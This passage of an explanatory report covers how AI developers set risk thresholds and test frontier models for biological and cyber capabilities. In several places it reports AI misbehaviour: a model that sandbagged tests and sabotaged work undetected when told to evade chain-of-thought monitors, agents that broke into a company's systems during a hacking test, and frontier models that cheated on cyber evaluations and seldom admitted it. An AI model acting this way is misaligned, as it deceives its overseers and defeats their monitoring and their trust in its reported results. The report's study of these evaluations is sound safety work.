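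Developers can define the same risk label differently. A model that significantly lowered the barriers for an unskilled person to build a known weapon would be Critical under Microsoft's framework. It could remain High under OpenAI's, which reserves Critical for new threats and for models that can carry out the whole process without people. Comparing a "High" model with a "Critical" one from another company therefore requires reading both definitions.

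The wording of xAI's framework is looser still. It gives numerical thresholds, but describes them as ones that xAI "may utilize".

### From a warning to a release

In August and September 2026, OpenAI took a model called GPT-6 Astra through the whole process, from early warning to publication.

OpenAI begins with automated tests. For each test, it sets a score in advance that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts. If the model has crossed it, staff write a Safeguards Report on how someone could cause severe harm, how well the protections work and what risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject.

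On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on early tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, began monitoring all of its work as an agent, and paused any internal use of Astra that did not meet the new security requirements.

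OpenAI was already dealing with a separate incident that did not involve Astra. AI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused its latest models' *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the new controls on 18 August. If monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the computing it covered.

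Testers meanwhile gathered more evidence, which OpenAI published on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days it found during the test. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level.

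OpenAI also judged that the safeguards were now good enough for release. In a set of tests that used *jailbreaks* (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters and account checks provided further protection. At first, only a small group of testers would get access for advanced cybersecurity work.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the decision. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) included a finding that weakened the company's own case. Much of the monitoring relies on reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes while working, and Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected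 too. OpenAI added that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions.

The threshold clearly prompted expensive precautions, but it is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own rule to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted some of Astra's development, continued some under stricter controls, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It formally declared the model Critical four days later, by which time it considered the safeguards ready. If the rule applies only after a formal decision, OpenAI never had to halt everything. If it applies once OpenAI can't rule out that a model is Critical, the company should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August, unless it had already specified the safeguards.

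In its 2025 framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it still described changes to the framework as future work, and when it declared Astra Critical two weeks later, it cited the existing thresholds. Outsiders therefore had no published standard for Critical models to check the safeguards against.

### Why most thresholds are in words

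Astra's perfect score illustrates the main difficulty with defining thresholds as test scores. If OpenAI had defined Critical as 90% on ExploitBench, a model that had memorised published flaws might have crossed the threshold without being able to find new ones. And once several models score 100%, the test can't show which of them is most dangerous. OpenAI could replace the test and keep the threshold because the threshold described a real-world ability.

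The first version of Anthropic's policy set more numerical requirements than the current one. It specified how much computing power testers should use for elicitation (1%, according to the changelog), a sixfold safety margin between the model tested and the danger point, and tests every three months. In October 2024 the company replaced the first two with general requirements and lengthened the testing interval to six months. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation was too immature to establish how large the margin should be.

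Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows that a numerical threshold can be hard to interpret, even when a company wants one. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the rate of progress. "Doubling" means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3). Doubling the rate of progress would then require an 81-fold gain in one year (9 × 9), rather than an 18-fold gain (2 × 9).

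Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026, after readers pointed out that it could instead mean doubling researchers' productivity. It revised the definition again in July, deciding that AI tools would not cross the threshold if they only kept the overall rate of progress from falling, however large their effect. For example, tools that kept progress at ninefold a year when it would otherwise have slowed to threefold would not cross it. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

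Numerical commitments let people see when a company has broken a promise. Anthropic's public history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a 2024 review of the company's own compliance. In the review, Anthropic admitted that some tests had omitted basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and taking the best, and that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. A promise to test "regularly" would have set no deadline to miss. Setting numbers in advance also makes it harder for managers to play down a worrying result when a release date is approaching.

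Developers can easily change even a precise commitment. After Anthropic missed a testing deadline, it said the delay had allowed better testing and extended the testing interval to six months. That may well have been the right decision, since rushed tests can miss abilities.

Safeguards raise the same issue. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for "sufficiently minimizing" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* replied that the new version was better organised and took misalignment more seriously, but that its sections on safeguards generally didn't specify a level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment". The complaint is fair, because a filter that fails once in ten attempts and one that fails once in ten thousand could both "sufficiently minimize" a risk if OpenAI's leaders said so.

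A developer can combine the two approaches. OpenAI's automated tests already have warning scores, which prompt a closer look without deciding the outcome. If OpenAI published those scores before testing a model, outsiders could tell when it owed them an explanation, and experts could still make the final judgement.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment

The most important revision so far came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Until then, the policy (2025) was, in its own words, a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the original policy required the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next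 level, regardless of what competitors were doing.

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The company wrote that it "cannot commit to following" its industry recommendations "unilaterally". Its plans and recommendations differ clearly at the higher biological threshold. Anthropic recommends that developers have security close to the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research institute, so that even well-funded attackers would struggle to steal the model. Anthropic itself promises to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones to more kinds of request, and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat.

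Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one company stops development while others continue with weak protections, it argues, the least careful companies set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) also presented the change, when announcing it, as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

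Some of the new reporting duties are substantial. Anthropic must say when it thinks its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models mean that its own add little risk. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, it must publish its analysis of competitors, and both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors, must approve. Since July it has also had to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report, which removes one ambiguity in the Seoul text. It also publishes safety goals in a "roadmap", but describes them as "not hard commitments".

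In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported on a review by the Future of Life Institute. The institute's outside reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds. They said this "moving the goalposts" had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios noted that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI and that several of the reviewers share its concerns.

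The value of Anthropic's old commitment to stop depends largely on how others would respond if a leading developer stopped. If competitors simply overtook it, the commitment would have added little safety, at a great disadvantage to the developer. If a pause alarmed governments or gave competitors a reason to pause too, Anthropic has given up something valuable. No company had tested this by February 2026, so neither side has much evidence.

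The change is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed, because its promise to hold back a model has no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic did explain the change publicly, as the preamble requires. But if a company can drop the central promise by publishing its reasons, that promise is much weaker than it appears in paragraph IV.

### What a competitor's behaviour can change

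Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also wait if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good protections and its own are worse.

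Suppose instead that Anthropic and two competitors are all a few months from such a model, and that one competitor has weak protections. Neither promise would apply, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is well protected. The company says it would still "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but that leaves it free to continue in a close race with at least one careless developer, which is a very plausible situation.

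Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for a danger if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

There is a sensible argument for this. If anyone can download an unprotected model that explains how to make a toxin, a strict filter on OpenAI's model does little to stop poisoners but still obstructs chemists. However, standards could fall in steps. Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor's stops 50%. A new OpenAI filter that stopped 60% would still be "more protective" than the competitor's, and a third company with a similar clause could then go down to 55%. The condition about overall risk should prevent this,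 but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

Competitors can affect OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI has to make the public announcement only when it formally lowers its requirements.

### Safety documents before training continues

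Most of these rules apply when a company wants to release a model, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before any release decision. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Ideally, each document would be a *safety case*, a structured argument that uses evidence to show how much risk an activity carries. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power routinely read safety cases. OpenAI called them an aspiration and said they would be difficult to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because new abilities emerge unpredictably.

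The procedure gives dissenters more power than the Preparedness Framework does. 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that someone outside the group that wrote the safety case would write a "dissent report" looking for flaws in it, and the training team would have to reply. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom could veto the training run. Training would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish the findings of its investigation.

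An individual veto would constrain OpenAI's leaders, who can overrule the Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework. But everyone with a veto would work for OpenAI. The company described the document as initial guidelines that it was still putting into practice, and said it was working on a framework to codify them.

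## How is help with biological and chemical weapons measured?

Most biological thresholds in developers' frameworks concern how much a model would help a person. Testers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon with a model's help, so they use substitutes. The cheapest are sets of questions that a computer can mark quickly. The largest laboratory trial so far involved 153 novices and lasted eight weeks.

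### Questions about laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions about laboratory methods and why experiments fail. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, produced it with the Center for AI Safety. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Beam, the model the report covers, was tested on only the 107 questions (out of 279) that don't need images, so its score can't be compared with scores on the whole test.

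ProtocolQA describes a failed experiment and asks how to fix the protocol. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has a similar aim but uses experts' own unpublished procedures, which makes the answers harder to find online.

Expert virologists average 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. The test measures how well a model can explain problems such as why a cell culture died, but not whether a novice would know what to ask the model, notice a wrong answer or have the manual skill to follow a correct one.

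The VCT also no longer separates the best models. Anthropic treats a score as notable if it matches the experts' average, and its recent models have all scored far above that. When the company updated its version of the test, the ranking of two older models reversed. Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, while Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55%. A gap of three or four points is therefore very weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

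A low score can be more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer basic troubleshooting questions is unlikely to guide anyone through a difficult procedure, provided the score reflects its full ability. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for some tests because the normal version refused too many questions, but even the helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed.

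Memorised answers make a model look more capable than it is. SecureBio keeps some questions entirely private and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. It also gives developers only summary results, so they can't train a model to improve on particular questions.

### Longer tasks for AI agents

A weapons project involves many steps, and an error in one can ruin the rest. In two of Anthropic's tests, a model therefore works as an agent to design a complete process for acquiring a pathogen. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. These tests show whether the model can keep a long plan coherent, but nobody carries out the plan.

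One test measures whether a model can design DNA that would get past synthesis companies' screening of orders. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic intends to drop the test because the automatic marking may reject designs that could work and accept others that would never produce a functioning virus.

Some tasks use harmless problems to test for skills that could help an expert create something new. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied unpublished data on RNA sequences and asked models to predict how well other sequences would perform and to design better ones. Dyno had already given the exercise to 57 people from the top of the American job market for this work. Mythos 5.1 outperformed three-quarters of them at design and 90% at prediction, and in one of its eight attempts it beat the best human at prediction.

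Anthropic calls this ability necessary but insufficient for designing new biological threats. The result may also underestimate what the model can do, because the model was limited to two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the small units of text that models process). Higher limits might have raised its score.

### What experts see that automated tests miss

In expert red-teaming, specialists use a model to try to develop a catastrophic scenario, then rate how much it helped. Anthropic's scale runs from 0, for a model that offers nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for one that offers rare insights few experts could provide. Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists gave it a 3, meaning that they thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third chemist gave it a 0.

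None of the automated tests in that system card covers chemical weapons, so the published evidence on chemistry depends heavily on a few people whose ratings spanned most of the scale. It would help to use larger panels and to have all three chemists try the same tasks, since a model can be excellent at one part of a field and useless at another.

Red-teamers find faults that don't show up in exam scores. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1's answers contained errors of a factor of ten or more, guesses presented as figures, and assurances that real obstacles weren't a problem. The model usually corrected itself when challenged, so users who knew enough to challenge it got better plans, while others were left with the errors in theirs. This suggests that a model could help experts considerably while misleading novices, which is a good reason to run tests with both groups.

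The ratings still depend on experts guessing what they could have done without the model. A randomised trial replaces that guess with a comparison group that works without the model.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025. Participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many resembled the people with "basic technical backgrounds" in Anthropic's lower threshold.

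Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before being assigned to a group. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, without protocols or technical instruction, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

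The tasks imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had specified in advance, was the share of people who completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
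| Growing cells, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. By that standard, the models made no significant difference to the main outcome. They did help regular attenders to grow cells, but this was one of several comparisons, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

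The other secondary results mostly favoured the group with AI models. That group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, although none of those differences was significant among all participants. It grew cells successfully about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. More of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also combined data from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern a positive trend.

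Participants' experiences help explain why the benefit wasn't larger. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out. Heavy users did no better at growing cells than light users.

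The trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, simplified the DNA work and split the process into separate tasks, so a novice working alone would face more obstacles. But a determined attacker might work for longer than eight weeks and learn to use the models better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in August 2025 and are now more than a year old.

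### How much a null result can tell us

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculated that about 75 people per group would give them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. With rates near 5%, a study of that size is much less informative.

Suppose a model really does double novices' success from 5% to 10%. Among 1,000 people attempting something dangerous, that would mean 50 more successes. Researchers commonly want a trial to have at least 80% *power*, an 80% chance of finding a significant result if the effect is real. For a standard test that looks for a difference in either direction, the number of people needed in each group is:

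n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)²

The figure 0.075 is the average of the two success rates. The multiplier 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.842 provides the 80% power. The top of the formula comes to about 1.086 and the bottom to 0.0025, so the trial needs about 435 people per group, or 870 altogether. The same method gives these numbers for other effects:

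| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 5% | 15% | 141 |
| 5% | 20% | 76 |
| 20% | 40% | 82 |

A trial with 76 people in each group can therefore detect a quadrupling from 5% to 20% reasonably well, but it will usually miss a doubling. Hong and colleagues tested only for improvement, which would reduce the group size needed to detect a doubling from 435 to about 343, still more than four times the size of their groups. They calculated that they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

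The main result is consistent with anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. It is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that the models were safe. Even a small increase in the success rate could matter if enough people tried.

Larger trials would be expensive, since each participant needs weeks of laboratory time. Researchers can get more information from a small trial by recording intermediate steps, which more people complete than the whole procedure. Those steps matter less than the final outcome, though, and a model that helps people start a procedure may not help them finish it.

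### Other trials with novices and experts

Models from the same period gave novices much more help with written work. Scale Labs, working with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley, tested non-experts on computer-based biosecurity tasks. Non-experts with models outperformed trained experts on several tests. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), which compares this study with Hong's, reports that they were about four times as accurate as non-experts with only the internet.

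The two results are compatible because a novice can copy a correct answer from a model into a test, but needs practice to keep a cell culture free of contamination. Developers who rely on written tests alone will probably overestimate what a novice could do in a laboratory. Their estimates might be much more accurate for someone who already has the practical skills.

Before Hong's trial, laboratory studies were rare and either very small or short. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that compared people using AI and the internet with people using the internet alone. Google DeepMind has reported a trial by Panoplia Laboratories, the former name of Active Site, the organisation behind Hong's study. The two names in developers' reports therefore refer to the same team. Hong's trial was partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry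 body founded by AI developers. The trial's funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

Anthropic has concentrated on people with more training. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview included two uplift trials, based on a virology protocol and a catastrophic biology scenario. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five PhD biologists with people skilled in using AI. Each team had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included plant disease specialists.

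The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. But every team had the model, so the exercise didn't measure how well they would have done without it. Five teams are also too few to establish that specialists and generalists perform equally well.

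These exercises and Hong's trial measure different things. Hong's trial is evidence about whether a model helps someone with basic training produce a known threat, while Anthropic's exercise is evidence about whether a capable team could use a model in place of a rare specialist, which Anthropic's higher threshold requires. A model could cross that threshold even if it did very little for novices.

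### Adding protections without proof

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated stronger protections against weapons development without concluding that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. Anthropic explained that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. OpenAI used the same reasoning two months later, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology while acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence, and again in August 2026 for GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability.

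Protections can be worth adopting even when a model is probably harmless. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and that adequate protections would cost $10 million. If the protections work, they are worth having whenever the expected damage from an unprotected dangerous model exceeds $50 million, because 20% of $50 million is $10 million. A serious biological attack could cost far more than that, so waiting for proof would be a poor choice.

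The approach also handles weak evidence sensibly. A developer can't use a null result from a small trial to justify removing protections, because the trial didn't rule out a worrying effect.

Adding protections as a precaution leaves the public knowing less about a model's capabilities, because the developer then has less reason to find out whether the model needed them. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant protections are already in place. More than a year after Opus 4, it still describes Mythos 5.1 as "conservatively treated" as having the lower biological capability. Readers can see that Anthropic has been cautious, but not how much help its models would give without filters.

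Anthropic has been less consistent about its higher threshold. When it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model hadn't crossed that threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If Anthropic had applied the standard it used for Opus 4, it might well have treated the threshold as crossed. Instead, it restricted access to some research biology that could also serve attackers. Those restrictions resemble part of what crossing the threshold would have triggered, so the practical difference may be modest.

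### The latest decisions

In November 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. The system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes 16-hour exercises on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the results without the model. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth exercise said they couldn't have finished in the time allowed without the model.

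However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model still exaggerated how new its ideas were and cited work that was only superficially relevant. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

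Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews system cards, agreed with the decision but had doubts about how Anthropic reached it. He wanted to know what result would have triggered the threshold, and described the company's method as gathering data and then going by "vibes". He also doubted that Anthropic would get enough warning from a series of modest improvements before a model advanced suddenly or someone worked out how to overcome the model's weaknesses.

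His first complaint is strong. Anthropic does set notable scores for its automated tests, but Mythos 5.1 had already exceeded most of them without crossing the higher threshold. Anthropic based that decision mainly on experts' accounts of the model's poor judgement and lack of original ideas. Those are sensible considerations, but Anthropic could say in advance how highly experts would have to rate the feasibility or originality of a model's ideas.

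Sudden advances are harder to deal with. A series of tests on finished models can show a trend, but it can't show what users will be able to do after release with better tools and more practice. Anthropic says that even experienced researchers still find it difficult to draw out a model's full scientific ability.

OpenAI added several biology tests for GPT-6.2 in November 2026. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. Another has the model invent methods in computational biology and grades their accuracy and novelty separately. In a third, an outside company, Sequitur Research, had GPT-6.2 Astra carry out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. These tests are better evidence of whether a model could do original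 research than of whether it could teach a novice, so they are more relevant to OpenAI's Critical threshold than to High. They are exploratory, and 21 results is a small sample, so OpenAI would be unwise to base a decision on them alone.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) considers several kinds of evidence about whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google works through how an attack might happen, assesses the model against the company's Critical Capability Level, and uses question-based tests and independent external testing. It also examines whether the model recognised that it was being tested or deliberately underperformed.

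Meta's "uniquely enable" test requires knowing what people could already do with other companies' models. A trial like Hong's can't show this because it compares AI with the internet alone. It would need a third group using a rival's model, and more participants to detect what would probably be a smaller difference. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Meta a D+ for risk assessment across all dangers, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. The index credited Meta with publishing more detail about how it identifies threats, but recommended that it make its thresholds measurable.

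## How is the ability to carry out cyberattacks measured?

Testers can let a model carry out a whole cyberattack on computers they own and use software to check whether it worked. This makes cyber tests easier to score than biological ones, which rely on substitutes for the real task. It also makes them dangerous, and in 2026 models from four companies got into computers that didn't belong to the testers.

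### From puzzles to unknown flaws

The smallest tests are *capture-the-flag* puzzles, which come from hacking competitions. A tester gives the model a program or website with a deliberate weakness, which the model must exploit to retrieve hidden text called the flag. Cybench, a widely used set, has 40 of these puzzles, so a score of 75% means that the model retrieved 30 flags. Such a score shows that the model can use standard methods. But each puzzle is designed to be solvable and nobody is defending it, whereas a real attacker may spend weeks on a system with no usable weakness.

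CyberGym uses known flaws in real open-source software. The model receives the code and a description of a flaw and must write an input that triggers it. The score is the share of flaws it reproduces. The task is closer to an attacker's work because the programs are large and messy. However, the model is told roughly what to look for, and crashing a program falls far short of taking control of it. ExploitBench requires a complete working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitGym, which Willison (2026) traces to a May 2026 paper, sets a similar task.

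A *cyber range* is a simulated network for the model to attack. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built one called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Testers report how many runs reached the end and how many steps the model completed on average. The average is useful because a model that fails at step 31 is far more worrying than one that fails at step 3. A high score shows that the model can follow a long plan and recover from mistakes. But the network is undefended, and the model starts with some access to it.

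In the most realistic tests, the model searches for unknown flaws in software that people actually use. There is no complete list of these flaws, so testers report how many the model found instead of a percentage. That number depends on how much code the model searched, how much computing power it used and how strictly people checked its findings.

A flaw may also be useless on its own. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, describes how Astra ran its own code inside part of a common browser. Irregular had switched off a second layer of protection, and an attacker would need another flaw to get past that layer in an ordinary browser.

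### Why the number of tries matters

Suppose a model breaks into a practice computer in 20% of single tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that it fails 12 times in a row is 0.8¹², or about 7%, so it succeeds at least once in 12 tries about 93% of the time. The 93% figure is the relevant one if an attacker can easily retry, and the 20% figure is if defenders would catch the attacker after the first failure.

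Repeated tries at a puzzle often aren't independent, and an average score can hide this. For example, two models could each score 20% on the same ten puzzles. One has a 20% chance on every puzzle, so after 12 tries at each it will probably have solved nine or all ten. The other always solves the same two and never the rest, so it will still have solved only two. Readers can't tell these models apart unless the developer reports both the single-try score and the share of puzzles solved at least once.

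Readers also need to know the token budget. In its standard set of short tasks, the AI Security Institute limits each model to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare results over time. On its cyber ranges it allows up to 100 million, and the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says performance would probably still improve beyond that. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time with the 2.5 million limit, and all six every time without it. The institute also deliberately runs models with simple tools, which lowers their scores.

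Most published results are based on only a few runs because long runs are expensive. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%.

Some scores are too high because the model cheated. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute checked five frontier models for forbidden shortcuts in cyber tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five took them. When asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. Evaluators therefore have to review what a model did before trusting its score.

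### How the tests ran out

By spring 2026, many of these tests were too easy. Every leading model had been fully solving the institute's basic tasks since at least February, according to The Decoder. At the hardest level, called "Expert", GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 had scored 52.4%.

To learn more from its tasks, the institute estimates how long a human expert would need for each one. It then works out the length of the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, called the model's *time horizon*. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, the institute estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the figure to 4.7 months.

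Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. The longest task in the set would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the institute couldn't tell how much longer a task would have to be before the model started failing. The token limit kept scores comparable but understated the models' abilities. Removing it raised success rates so much that the institute could no longer calculate a time horizon.

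An open-ended search for flaws in real software has no maximum score, unlike a puzzle test. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in real software, and it restricted access to the model. After that, small gains on a puzzle test were of little use for judging the danger.

Ranges lasted a little longer. The next table gives the institute's results, all without the developers' usual cyber filters for the Zero Energy runs.

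| Range | Design | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended network with a planted way in | Mythos Preview: 6 of 10; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Second undefended network | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger defences and no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

The Mythos Preview figures come from a later version of the model than the one the institute first tested. The earlier version had never completed Cooling Tower. A developer that tests one version and releases a later one can therefore underestimate what the released model can do, even if both versions have the same name.

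### Telling High from Critical

OpenAI released its first model with a High cyber rating in February 2026, and it gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. To be rated Critical, a model must be able to exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or carry out a new kind of attack when given a broad goal. Tests that use puzzles or known flaws can't show that a model can do either, because the tester has already supplied a weakness.

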